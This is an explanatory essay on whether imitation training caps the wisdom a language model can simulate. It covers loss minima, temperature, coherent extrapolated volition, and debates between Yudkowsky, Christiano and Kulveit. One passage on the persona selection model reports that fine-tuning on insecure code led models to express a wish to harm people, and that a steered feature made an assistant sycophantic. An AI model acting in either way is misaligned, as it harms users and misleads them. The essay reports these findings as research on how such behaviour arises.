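# Whether imitating human text caps simulated wisdom at the level of the training corpus

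## What would it mean for a language model to simulate someone wiser than any human author?

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build one by training it on a very large body of human writing, its corpus, and then training it further to act as an assistant. Several people who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their users and makers intend, have suggested using a model's predictions to choose an AI's values. The model would predict what people would conclude if they were wiser and better informed and had longer to think, and the AI would act on that prediction, so nobody would have to write the values down.

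One objection, the ceiling argument, is that no one wiser than every human author has ever written anything for a model to learn from. On this view, a model learns to continue the writing of actual authors, some of them very wise, so at best it can simulate the wisest of them.

### Predicting the next token

Given the beginning of a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Many people would finish the sentence "A goldfish can remember things for about three ..." with "seconds", which is a myth. People who have read about experiments on fish would write "months". Suppose 70 percent of writers choose "seconds" and 30 percent choose "months".

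During training, software compares the model's probabilities with the token the author actually wrote. It then changes the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so that this token would have been a little more probable. The quantity that training pushes down is the cross-entropy loss:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, N for the number of tokens in the corpus, and xₜ for the token at position t. The term p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) is the probability the model assigns to that token given all the earlier ones, log is the natural logarithm, and Σₜ sums over positions 1 to N. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.7 adds about 0.36 to the sum, while one to which it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6, so confident mistakes increase the sum far more.

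The ceiling argument depends on where this loss reaches its minimum. On the goldfish sentence, the average loss is lowest, at about 0.61, when the model gives "seconds" 0.7 and "months" 0.3, the proportions in which writers use them. A model that gave "months" 0.99 would be right about goldfish, but it would predict the writers badly. Its average loss would be about 3.2, and training would move it back toward the writers' proportions. Knowing the truth lowers the loss only where it helps the model predict what somebody wrote.

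To produce text, software draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks unlikely tokens. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. The goldfish sentence ends in "seconds" 70 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, about 84 percent at 0.5, and about 99 percent at 0.2. Low temperatures get rid of rare slips and odd choices, but when the most common answer is wrong, they make it appear more often.

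The probabilities also depend on all the preceding text. If the same sentence appears in a fish biologist's magazine column about popular myths, "months" becomes by far the more likely ending. To predict well, a model therefore has to infer from the text so far what sort of person is writing.

### One model, many authors

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a language model to an author who must understand the characters in a story. It begins with the base model, which has learned to predict the next token of its corpus and has had no other training. Even a base model must do something equivalent to multiplication to continue a worked solution of 347 × 28, and something equivalent to psychology to continue a story. In one passage that an Anthropic base model completed, Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a post that he has quietly wanted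 for months, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To complete the passage, the model needs some representation of what David wants, what Linda does not know, and what kind of writer tells such stories.

Marks and colleagues use the term "persona" for a character that a model can enact. A simulated author is the persona whose text the model is continuing at a given moment, and it is distinct from the model. Some writers compare the model to the laws of physics and the simulated author to a body that moves under them. The comparison helps show why a more powerful predictor need not simulate more powerful thinkers. Given the first half of a muddled forum post, a better model imitates the writer's confusion more accurately in the second half.

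The assistants people use have also gone through post-training, which covers all training after the base model. Developers fine-tune the model on chosen examples of good replies. They also use reinforcement learning, which scores the model's replies and makes high-scoring ones more likely. Marks and colleagues argue that post-training mostly refines one persona, the Assistant, from the many the model has already learned by predicting text.

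Their best evidence is that narrow training can oddly change unrelated behavior. Models fine-tuned to use archaic names for birds also began to state that the United States has 38 states, as a nineteenth-century author might. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code began to express a wish to harm people. This second effect disappeared when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, presumably because writing it on request doesn't suggest a malicious author. Researchers also found evidence inside the networks. When they artificially activated an internal feature that responds to sycophancy in human writing, the Assistant became sycophantic.

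Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behavior the thesis explains. If it explains most of that behavior, then asking for very wise advice means asking for a persona wise enough to give it, and the corpus may contain no examples of such a persona.

### What counts as wisdom

Whether such a persona is missing depends on what wisdom is. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a suite of abilities for solving intractable problems, which are those that analytic techniques such as optimization can't solve. Solving tricky integrals is clever, but few people would call it wise. In the paper's examples, Willa persuades her quarreling children to compromise over money for the sake of their relationship as siblings. Daphne, a world-class cardiologist, consults a junior colleague who knows more about a patient's history. Ron, a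 political consultant, imagines that his candidate has already lost the election and asks what might have caused it.

On this account, wisdom has two layers. The first is object-level strategies, which produce candidate solutions. Many of these strategies are rules of thumb, such as putting family first or avoiding the worst case, but there are too many of them and they conflict ("look before you leap" against "he who hesitates is lost"). So a wise person also needs metacognitive strategies to manage the others by seeking missing information, choosing between conflicting rules and checking whether the result makes sense. These include intellectual humility and the habit of looking for other people's perspectives.

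Johnson and colleagues' list of what makes a problem intractable can be used to divide wisdom further, into a practical part and a moral part, and the ceiling argument may not apply equally to both. Some problems are hard because nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes. There may be too many possibilities to list, the underlying process may keep changing, or the situation may be far outside past experience. The practical part of wisdom is judging well how things will turn out in such conditions, and Ron's work is nearly all of this kind. Other problems are hard because the goals are unclear. Two values may share no common scale, or the choice may change what the chooser wants. The moral part is judging what is worth wanting, and Willa needs a good deal of it. Ron will eventually find out whether his client lost, but Willa will never get comparable evidence of whether she weighed money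 against kinship correctly.

Johnson and colleagues also reject the idea that wisdom belongs to a rare elite, since most people have moments of both wisdom and folly. This makes "wiser than any human author" ambiguous. A simulated adviser might surpass every author by being consistently as wise as good authors are on their best days, or it might reach judgments that no author has ever reached. The second is much harder, and the more ambitious alignment proposals seem to require it.

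### The idealized reflector

Those proposals appeal to an idealized reflector, an imagined person or group with better information, more time and fewer reasoning errors than any real one. The idea is older than AI. Ideal observer theories in ethics, such as Roderick Firth's (1952), hold that an act is right if a fully informed and impartial observer would approve of it. Ideal advisor theories, such as Peter Railton's, hold that something is good for a person if a fully informed, clear-thinking version of them would want the actual person to want it.

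The best-known version in alignment is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). It begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B all along. He proposes that a very powerful AI should act on the volition of humankind, meaning what people would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up farther together.

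Each condition addresses a different problem. Knowing more corrects mistakes like Fred's. Thinking faster covers the case where another week's thought would reveal a simpler plan. Being more the people we wished we were covers the case where Fred wants to murder Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred is never a reason to kill and would be horrified at himself once the hatred faded. Growing up together accounts for people's influence on one another, since nobody's views mature in isolation. The AI then acts only where the wishes of these improved people cohere. A strong, clear preference in 10 percent of humanity might counter a weak and confused one in 60 percent, so this is not a majority vote. Arbital's wiki entry *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* puts the first two conditions more strongly, so that people would know everything the AI knew and could think as fast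 as it does.

Yudkowsky's concept of distance helps measure how far such a person is from anyone who has written a book. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is now. Fred would agree about the diamond at once. But suppose Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and the question is what the code of a friendly AI should look like. He would need years of education, different possible Freds would probably write different code, and today's Fred might not recognize any of those Freds as himself. At the greatest distances, a person cannot understand his own extrapolated wish. Yudkowsky would therefore let distance weaken the reflector's positive instructions much faster than its warnings.

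How far a model has to extrapolate also matters for imitation. People constantly learn a fact, change their minds and write about it, so a corpus has many examples of short extrapolations but none of the longest ones.

### Why a language model looked like a way to build one

In 2004 Yudkowsky did not specify a procedure for working out a person's volition. He supposed that the AI might start from a readout of the person's brain, or from an approximate model of their mind, and would then do "something complicated". The task is essentially prediction, and *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, describes the AI as predicting what an idealized version of us would want. Language models predict people from their writing, without a brain scan. Jan Leike, then a leader of alignment work at OpenAI, told 80,000 Hours in a 2023 interview that language models help with alignment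 because they understand natural language and know a great deal about humans.

In March 2023 Leike published *A proposal for importing society's values*, a plan that draws on this knowledge. A forum post in *Culture War Roundup for the week of March 13, 2023* (2023) summarizes it. Organizers would assemble mini-publics, small groups of randomly selected citizens, to deliberate on value-laden questions. A model would train on the record of these deliberations and learn to represent the range of views in the population. It could then simulate deliberations on new questions at a small fraction of the cost of holding them. Leike called this simulated deliberative democracy and presented it as his own idea, not OpenAI's plan.

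In *Alignment: "Do what I would have wanted you to do"*, Oleg Trott (2024) imagines a language model with a much better learning algorithm than today's. A prompt, the text that a user gives a model to continue, turns it into an agent whose goal is to do what some person X would have wanted after considering the matter carefully for a while. X is the person as he or she was before the AI became superhuman, so the AI gains nothing by manipulating X afterward. The agent also has no rewards to pursue. Because the goal is in plain language, Trott expects a smarter model to understand it better. He would add other respected people to X in case one person's judgment is wrong.

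A commenter congratulated Trott on reinventing a single-person version of coherent extrapolated volition. Another suggested the more modest target of someone twice as smart, thinking ten times as long with ten times the information, who might reach fairly stable conclusions even if unlimited reflection never did.

The ceiling argument applies more strongly to Trott's plan than to Leike's. Leike's model would have recordings of ordinary citizens deliberating under good conditions, and the citizens it simulated would not have to be wiser than the real ones. Trott's model has to simulate X thinking better than X ever has on paper. It has never seen writing by even a modestly improved X, though it may have seen writing by other people who thought harder than X.

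### Ability, output and further training

"The model cannot be wiser than its authors" can mean two things. It can mean that training on human text cannot give a model abilities that the authors lacked. It can also mean that a faithful predictor writes only what humans would have written, whatever it can work out. The second limit can apply even when the model has the correct information, as with how long a goldfish's memory lasts. A model that gives "months" a high probability in the biologist's column, and a low one elsewhere, has the correct information but will still write "seconds" most of the time.

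The LessWrong essay *A “Bitter Lesson” Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI* similarly argues that a base model learns to predict people with IQs between 50 and 150, but not people with an IQ of 1,000, because there are none in its data. The argument applies even if the network is large enough that it could have learned to imitate such people from their writing. Spare capacity doesn't give the network that ability, but the example shows that a base model's size need not be what limits its writing.

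Post-training might get the Assistant to say "months" to everyone, which would only use what the base model already had. It might also build abilities that imitation never supplied, most plausibly where the reward is checkable, meaning that it comes from a test of correctness that does not depend on human opinion, such as a proof checker or the result of a game.

Trott's plan relies on prompting alone, so a ceiling on the wisdom of the model's output would be enough to make it fail. The first commenters to object argued that a base model would just write whatever usually follows such a prompt on the internet. A developer willing to keep training the model can get around that ceiling, but needs a way to tell which of two answers is wiser.

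## Why might imitation set an upper limit on simulated wisdom?

The argument that imitation sets a ceiling usually comes up in conversation. A commenter on one of Yudkowsky's posts recalled hearing skilled Google engineers say that neural networks of any size must stop at human-level intelligence because the internet is itself human-level. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives a more careful version, in which a generative model learns to imitate the distribution of its training data, so if people produced the data, there is little reason to expect the model to outdo them at whatever they were trying to do. Zhang and colleagues state the argument to find exceptions to it, and they report chess models with higher ratings than any player in their training data. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, looked for earlier discussion of whether imitation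 is a ceiling and found very little.

### The premises

As a claim about ability, the argument goes like this:

1. Training on human text rewards a model only for predicting what authors wrote.
2. Predicting what authors wrote takes no ability that the authors lacked.
3. A model acquires only the abilities that its training rewards.
4. Therefore, a model trained on human text has no ability that all its authors lacked, and it cannot work out what someone wiser than all of them would conclude.

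As a claim about output, it needs different premises:

1. The loss is lowest when a model gives each continuation the probability with which human authors write it.
2. With enough data, parameters and computing power, training brings a model close to that minimum.
3. Every continuation that human authors write comes from someone no wiser than the wisest of them.
4. Therefore, text sampled from a well-trained model is no wiser than what the wisest author would write.

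Yudkowsky replies that predicting a writer can take more intelligence than being that writer, which challenges only the claim about ability. Even if he is right, a model that could work out an idealized reflector's verdict would still write the verdict an ordinary author would have given.

Cunningham gives an example in which the two limits differ. Suppose the corpus contains a long series of astronomical observations with a cycle that no astronomer has noticed. A model might learn the cycle because that helps it predict the next observation. If a prompt in question-and-answer format asks where Venus will be on June 16, the model should give the astronomers' answer, since that answer usually follows such a question. If the prompt is instead the start of an observer's record for June 16, the model should use the cycle and do better than the astronomers. The example is hypothetical, and Cunningham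 knows of no clear real case.

The example depends on text that records what happened as well as what people expected. Election results are in the corpus, so a model could in principle learn to judge campaigns better than Ron, the political consultant. Problems like Willa's leave no such record, so this way of surpassing the people who wrote the corpus is much more promising for practical wisdom than for moral wisdom.

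### Why the best predictor reproduces human text

The premise about where the loss is lowest follows from a short calculation. For a given context, let p(x) be the probability that a human author continues with x, and let q(x) be the probability that the model gives to x. The expected loss is then

−Σ p(x) log q(x) = −Σ p(x) log p(x) + Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)]

The two sides are equal because log [p(x)/q(x)] is log p(x) − log q(x), so the terms in log p(x) cancel. On the right, the first sum is the entropy of human text, which measures how unpredictable people are in that context. It does not contain q, so training cannot change it. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the data, which is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. The best possible predictor therefore reproduces the human distribution exactly.

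*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) calls the divergence "excess entropy". It adds that finding out how much of a model's loss on a particular word is excess requires asking people what they would have written. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) interprets measured losses by assuming that a model with infinite data, parameters and computing power would match the data distribution exactly.

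Real models have not reached that point. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, trained small models on children's stories and Wikipedia articles. They explain most of the remaining loss by how far back in the text a model can usefully look, a distance that grows with training data. This gap doesn't make the output wiser, because a model that misses a clue three pages back predicts the author less accurately, and nothing makes its mistakes tend toward wisdom.

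Information theory gives another limit, which does not depend on how wise the authors are. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) defines a task's reliability ceiling as I(X;Y)/H(Y), the fraction of the uncertainty about the desired output Y that the prompt X can remove. No model of any size can exceed it. For a formal proof, the ceiling is 1 even if no human has found the proof, because the problem statement determines what counts as correct. This limit therefore allows for answers that no author could have given.

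Majumdar puts open-ended advice in a different class of tasks, where no amount of added context would settle the answer because correctness depends on subjective factors with no fixed value. If he is right about moral questions, there may be no single verdict that an idealized reflector would reach, a problem that exists before anyone trains a model. As evidence, he notes that the leading models' scores have clustered well below the maximum on most writing benchmarks, but are nearly perfect on the mathematics benchmarks where they have clustered. That fits his account, but inconsistent grading of the writing would produce the same pattern.

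### A wise judge's verdict

Suppose a prompt describes a family dispute over an inheritance, introduces a judge famous for her wisdom, and ends just before her verdict. Suppose also that passages like this in the corpus continue with the conventional view 70 percent of the time, a common dissent 25 percent, and the view an idealized reflector would reach 5 percent.

The entropy of these proportions is about 0.75, so no model can have a lower expected loss here. A model that gave the reflector's view 90 percent and each of the others 5 percent would have an expected loss of about 2.85. Giving the reflector's view too little probability also raises the loss. A model that gave it only 0.1 percent and divided the rest between the other two in proportion would have an expected loss about 0.15 above the minimum. The perfect predictor therefore has to represent the wisest view and how rare it is,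 and it writes that view one time in twenty.

Lowering the temperature makes this worse. At 0.5, the conventional view rises to about 88 percent and the reflector's falls to about 0.5 percent. A temperature of 2 would lift the reflector's view to about 14 percent, but it would also make every slip and piece of nonsense more likely, and no temperature can move the least common of three views into first place. (This treats a verdict as a single choice. In practice a verdict runs over many tokens, and the software applies the temperature to each one.)

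A model that predicts text faithfully can still be much less wise than the wisest author. Zhang and colleagues prove this for a setting where a randomly chosen expert answers each question. A perfect predictor reproduces the average of the experts' answer distributions, so its expected score is the average of their scores, and at least one expert does as well or better. If one judge in twenty always gives the reflector's verdict and the others never do, the model matches that verdict only 5 percent of the time.

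A better prompt can close much of that gap. Suppose that the same 5 percent of judges hold the reflector's outlook on every case, and that the prompt now includes an earlier ruling that all of them would give but only 20 percent of other judges would. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this judge is one of the 5 percent rises to about 21 percent. With two such rulings it is about 57 percent, and with three about 87 percent. A perfect predictor would assign these probabilities, so its output would approach that of the wisest judges in the corpus. But whoever writes the prompt has to know already which rulings are the wise ones.

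Changing the temperature doesn't help if the corpus never contains the reflector's view. The loss is then lowest when the model gives that view a probability of zero, and zero raised to any positive power is still zero. Actual networks give every string of tokens some tiny probability, but the formula gives no reason to expect the reflector's view to be more probable than other strings that nobody wrote.

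### Prompts unlike any in the corpus

The expected-loss calculation constrains a model only where there is human text to compare it with. Expected loss is an average over contexts, weighted by how often each occurs, so a context that never occurs contributes nothing. For example, a prompt might introduce the findings of a council that has studied a moral question for a thousand years. Novelists have written scenes like this, but no such council has published anything, so two models with exactly the same loss on the whole corpus could complete the prompt in completely different ways.

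Zhang and colleagues' proof has the same restriction, since it assumes that every possible input has some chance of appearing in the training data. They acknowledge that this assumption fails in chess after about move 15, because there are more possible games than atoms in the universe. After that, a model's play depends on how it generalizes from the positions in its data.

How a model generalizes depends on what it has learned in order to predict so many people. The forum post *what kinds of algorithms do multi human imitators learn*, which Joar Skalse co-wrote, lists several possibilities, all openly speculative and based on less than an hour's thought. A model might contain something like a separate imitation of each kind of author and blend them when given an unfamiliar prompt, so its output would look like a typical human's. Or it might contain one general model of the world and a way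 of reasoning about what a particular writer knows and believes. Such a model could write convincingly as a Zen Buddhist supporter of Donald Trump, even if all the Trump supporters in its corpus were Christians. The post suggests that reinforcement learning could then set the imagined writer to someone who knows everything and is very rational.

The ceiling on output extends to unfamiliar prompts if models generalize by blending authors, but it may not if they reason about what an imagined writer would think. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, relies on the second possibility when he suggests that a good enough predictor could extrapolate to a wise person who has never existed. The loss formula doesn't determine which way models generalize, so the question is empirical.

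### The wisest author on each question

The output argument also assumes that "the wisest author" is one person. Daphne gives better advice about heart disease, and Willa about quarreling children. A model that answered medical questions like Daphne, family questions like Willa and campaign questions like Ron would be wiser overall than any of them, even if it never gave a better answer than the best of the three would.

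Cunningham calls a model superhuman in the "strong" sense if its average error is no greater than that of the best individual human, and in the "super-strong" sense if it does at least as well as the best human on each question separately. He thinks imitation can easily reach the strong standard, partly because people tend to write about what they know. That tendency fails when the people who write most about a subject understand it least, and he expects a model to answer questions about astrology like an astrologer.

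According to Cunningham, a model would need something more to reach the super-strong standard, such as combining what different people know to answer a question none of them could, starting from better assumptions about what patterns to expect, or drawing on tacit knowledge, which people use in their judgments but can't state. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study related mechanisms with simulated experts, each of whom generates data from a limited area of expertise. They find that several kinds of diversity in the data help a model surpass its sources.

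This weakens the ceiling argument considerably, because the idealized reflector can be missing from a corpus that contains all of the reflector's conclusions. Suppose there are ten disputed questions, and 5 percent of authors are right on each, independently of how they do on the others. Every correct answer appears many times in the corpus. But a given author has about a one in ten trillion chance of being right about all ten, so almost certainly nobody is. A model that draws its ten answers independently from the human distribution has the same chance. In this case, imitation gives the model all the right answers but no way to tell which ones they are.

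### A claim that the limit is structural

Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026) make a much broader claim in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*. They argue that a language model cannot reliably perform tasks beyond this horizon. A task lies beyond it if it requires output outside the convex hull of the training data (roughly, the region that blends of training examples can reach), causal reasoning that the model's learned correlations do not encode, or information from after the model's training. In their view, larger models, better prompts and fine-tuning cannot overcome the limit because it is built into next-token prediction.

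Their evidence comes from one electrical experiment, a short circuit in which diodes limit the voltage. They had a GPT-5.2-class model write scripts to simulate the readings, first from the nominal voltages and currents alone and then from the full experimental procedure. Real sensors measure voltage and current with separate noise, so the real readings departed from Ohm's law by about 0.006 ohms. The script based on nominal values alone calculated one quantity from the other, so its readings matched the law to within a ten-quadrillionth of an ohm. With the full procedure, the model produced voltages below 0.3 volts, though all the measured voltages were higher. It also failed, in somewhat different ways, when it wrote the numbers directly.

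These failures are weak evidence that human authors set a ceiling. Kimuya and colleagues compared the model with a circuit but did not ask physicists or students to invent readings from the same description, so the model may have done no worse than the people it learned from. Their conclusion about fine-tuning follows from their definitions, not from a test. The condition about causal reasoning is nearly circular, since a model will by definition fail a task that needs reasoning it has not learned. The convex-hull condition would predict failure on many examples that models handle well, because in a space with hundreds of dimensions, nearly every new example falls outside the hull of the earlier ones.

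Kimuya and colleagues partly retreat in their conclusion, where they say that the horizon is not a permanent barrier and that they don't claim models can never generate novel data. Their point that a model can assign a higher probability to a common falsehood than to a rare truth is easier to defend, but it again describes a ceiling on output.

### What the idealized reflector has that the wisest author lacks

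The idealized reflector has at least five advantages over any real author, and different replies to the ceiling argument address different advantages.

| What the wisest author lacks | Reply that claims to supply it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Pooling many authors; prediction that demands more than human ability | The most prolific writers on a subject may know the least, and some facts leave no trace in text |
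| Time to think | Longer reasoning before the model answers | No author has left an example of a thousand years' thought |
| Consistency | Pooling at a low temperature, which removes occasional slips | Where the most common view is wrong, it becomes more common |
| Freedom from bias | Pooling, if people's biases differ; reinforcement learning, if a checkable reward exposes them | Shared errors survive pooling, and moral questions have few checkable rewards |
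| Freedom from the assumptions of an era | Extrapolation to an author who never existed | Nearly everyone writing in the era shares the assumptions |

A model can extrapolate across some of these gaps more easily than others. The corpus contains hasty first drafts and books that took twenty years, so a model can learn how more time changes a person's writing, and it can learn the effect of better information in the same way. It has far fewer examples of people shedding the assumptions of their own time. A corpus that covers several centuries shows how such assumptions changed from one generation to the next, but no later author has yet corrected the assumptions of the present.

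## Does predicting human writing require more intelligence than producing it?

The ability version of the ceiling argument assumes that predicting what authors wrote takes no ability the authors lacked. In 2023 Yudkowsky disputed this premise by asking readers to imagine trying to predict the next word of every text on the internet. He argued that the task keeps getting harder beyond the intelligence of the smartest person who wrote any of it. His main critics agreed, but doubted that this reveals much about the models companies actually train.

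### Text that is easier to write than to predict

One of his examples uses a cryptographic hash, a function that turns text into a scrambled string. Computing a hash is quick, but recovering the text from it is impractical by design. Suppose a web page lists hashes, each followed by the password that produced it. The page's author only had to choose a password, run the function and copy out the result, but a model has to predict the password from the hash. If the password is eight random lowercase letters, there are about 209 billion possibilities. A model that can't reverse the hash can do no better than treat them all as equally likely, which adds about 26 to the sum in the loss formula, while a model that could reverse it would add nothing.

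A list of prime factors can also be harder to predict than to write. An author can produce the line "8,051, 83, 97" by multiplying two primes, but a model has to factor 8,051 to predict the "83" that follows it. Factoring becomes far harder than multiplying when the primes are hundreds of digits long.

Both examples depend on the order of the text. If the password came first, the model would only have to compute the hash, as the author did. One commenter pointed out that ordinary writing, too, often gives an outcome before the events that led to it, so a model has to reason backward to predict them.

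Yudkowsky also gives more ordinary examples. The scientists who wrote a paper's results section learned the results by running the experiment, but a model has to predict them without running it. Writers also have more time. Someone may spend an hour on a verse for a rap battle, while the model gets one pass through its layers for each token.

Errors are the most important example for simulating people. A man needs no skill to make a mistake in arithmetic, but predicting which mistake he will make requires knowing a good deal about both arithmetic and him. An actress who could predict his mistakes would make them when playing him on stage, but this would not show that she was equally bad at arithmetic. Yudkowsky inferred that predicting human text is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if models did it by thinking the way humans do.

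### Tycho Brahe's record of Mars

In all these examples, somebody knows the answer when the text is written. The companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has an example in which the data contain a regularity that the person who recorded them never found. Its page *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* describes a hypothetical AI that has read only texts from before 1601 and has never heard of the astronomer Tycho Brahe. The AI has to predict each position of Mars that Brahe wrote in his journal.

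Mars usually drifts eastward against the stars, but about every 26 months it moves west for a while. Tycho Brahe recorded this motion but didn't find the law behind it. Johannes Kepler later used the records to show that planets move in ellipses. A model that worked out the ellipses would predict Brahe's entries better than Brahe himself could have, and better than a model that knew only his opinions about the planets. Training would therefore strengthen whatever parts of the network worked out the ellipses.

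Mars is also a more realistic example than the hash. Gradient descent, the usual training method, improves a network in small steps, so it needs partial successes to build on. A model can improve its predictions of Mars first by guessing that the planet will be near last night's position, then by learning its usual speed, and then by learning when it turns around. Training also rewards breaking a good hash function, but a guess that is nearly right produces a completely different string, so the network has no partial successes to learn from.

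### Christiano's replies

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, agreed that a good enough predictor of human text would become much smarter than a human. He objected to calling prediction harder than being a human, because a model can keep getting better at it more or less indefinitely, and GPT-4 was nowhere near the limit.

Christiano imagined a game of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted with the widely used RSA scheme. To play perfectly, a player has to break the encryption, which in some sense is much harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But a player who ignores the encrypted message and chooses at random still wins a third of the games. If a trained program wins 33 percent of the time, the difficulty of perfect play doesn't show how clever the program is. Similarly, the difficulty of perfect prediction shows little about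 how clever a language model is if it predicts imperfectly. Christiano thought that matching GPT-4's loss at GPT-4's task was probably much easier than matching a human at the human task.

Christiano also asked whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what a human would say, or *by way of* predicting it. Someone could ask a model for the outcome of a news story directly, or ask it to predict a person reasoning step by step about the outcome. If the second method gives better answers, some of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning steps, which lead to correct conclusions for the same reason they do when people use them. Christiano expected each method to be better in some respects. Asking directly can draw on the model's tacit knowledge about how news stories go, which people lack, but he thought copying human steps would be more useful for most economically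 valuable work.

The answer matters for anyone who wants a model to simulate an idealized reflector. If the model thinks in order to predict text, it may have judgment that never appears in its writing, and developers would have to find a way to elicit it. If it thinks by predicting the steps of human reasoning, developers could ask for more and better steps, though errors may accumulate in long outputs. Christiano thought that in the limit a model would have almost no use for the human steps. But he expected AI to transform the world well before then, so the question would stay empirical for the period that matters.

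### Limited models economize

Jan Kulveit, also an alignment researcher, accepted Yudkowsky's conclusion but thought much of the reasoning behind it was wrong. He argued that human brains also try to predict sensory input, and that with unlimited resources this task is as hard as predicting the internet. For example, a friend of his had helped analyze the data that revealed the Higgs boson, which required modeling the combined results of a very large number of particle collisions. But brains and language models both have limited resources, so in effect both have to favor the predictions that are worth the effort.

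We can therefore infer little about what a model learns from what the loss rewards. People would profit from predicting lottery numbers, and some try, but that doesn't show they can. Kulveit applied the point to errors as well. A person's random slips are about as hard to predict as the lottery, but the simplest way to predict systematic errors is often to repeat the faulty process that produced them. On this account, the actress sometimes gets the sum wrong by using the man's bad method, and she may not know a better one.

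Kulveit thought GPT-4 was superhuman in breadth because it modeled the writing of all humanity. He compared it to Amazon's recommendation software, which chooses products for a hundred million customers better than any one person could, though someone who studied one customer closely would probably choose better for that customer. Willa's skill with her quarreling children is more like knowing one customer well.

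Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) independently supports the distinction between what training rewards and what a network learns. It compares next-token training to evolution, which shaped human brains for reproduction without making people think about reproduction while they do arithmetic. It also describes Anthropic research on how a Claude model predicts where a line of text will break. The model represents its position in the line as a point on a helix in a six-dimensional space and compares positions by rotating the helix, a method nobody could have deduced from the loss formula.

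Yudkowsky replied that he had only been answering the claim that abilities humans lack are of no use in imitating them. He agreed that his point would be false as a general comparison between what humans evolved to do and what models are trained to do. Another commenter restated the narrower claim in terms of slope, saying that the loss still falls as a model at a human level of ability becomes more capable. Yudkowsky's argument therefore concerns the direction in which training pushes a model and doesn't establish how capable the model becomes.

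That is enough to refute the premise. It also leaves open whether any actual model has gone past its authors by predicting them.

### People against models at predicting text

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment that compared people and models directly. Sixty paid participants guessed the next token in passages from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and saw the right answer after each guess. Over 18,530 guesses, their average accuracy was 29 percent. GPT-3 scored 56 percent on the same text, and even GPT-Neo-125M, a tiny model by the standards of 2022, scored higher than every participant. Practice hardly helped, as seven people who each made more than 500 guesses, over roughly five hours, still scored between 26 and 32 percent.

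Models are trained to assign good probabilities, which accuracy doesn't measure. In a second experiment, 54 people saw a passage with two candidate tokens, the real one and one generated by a small GPT-2 model, and gave the probability that a particular one was real. From 1,640 comparisons, Shlegeris and colleagues estimated that people also have a higher loss than small GPT-2 models. Part of the gap probably exists because people are bad at stating calibrated probabilities, especially since they could choose only from eleven fixed percentages. Unfamiliar tokens may also have hurt the players in the first experiment, where the gap was considerably smaller for whole-word tokens.

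These results support Yudkowsky's claim that predicting and writing are different tasks. A person can write coherently by finding one reasonable continuation, but a model has to weigh all the plausible ones to predict well. Superhuman prediction can also have little practical value. The GPT-2 models that beat people at prediction wrote less coherently than people do and weren't a good source of advice. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that the models may have won by storing more general knowledge than a person can. Knowing thousands of obscure names helps predict web pages, but the ceiling argument is about a different kind of ability.

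### Models that predict orbits without Newton's laws

Vafa, Chang and colleagues ran an experiment close to the Brahe example in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They simulated 10 million solar systems using Newton's laws and wrote out the planets' positions as sequences totaling 20 billion tokens. They then trained a 109-million-parameter model to predict the next position. It predicted orbits in solar systems it had never seen almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would mean that its predictions accounted for all the variation in the positions.

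Vafa and colleagues tested whether the model had learned the law behind the orbits by training it further on a small number of examples of the gravitational force on a planet. A model that had already learned Newton's mechanics should need few examples, because force follows simply from the masses and positions. But this model predicted force poorly. They then used software to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. Newton's formula makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. For five samples of solar systems, the software found five different formulas, all nonsensical. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When a comparison model received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

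Vafa and colleagues found, in models of the board game Othello, the same economy that Kulveit described. The models' preferred moves were legal about 90 percent of the time. When the researchers trained a model to reconstruct the board from the moves so far, it often got the board wrong but the set of legal next moves right, so it had learned about as much of the board as it needed to predict the next move.

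*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues represented space. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, and their model had to learn which of these were near each other. Liu's team used continuous coordinates on simpler simulated orbits, and added noise during training so that the model would learn to recover from small mistakes. Their model learned Kepler's ellipses, and they could read an orbit's dimensions almost perfectly from the model's internal activity. The model represented Newton's forces precisely only when they limited it to the two most recent positions.

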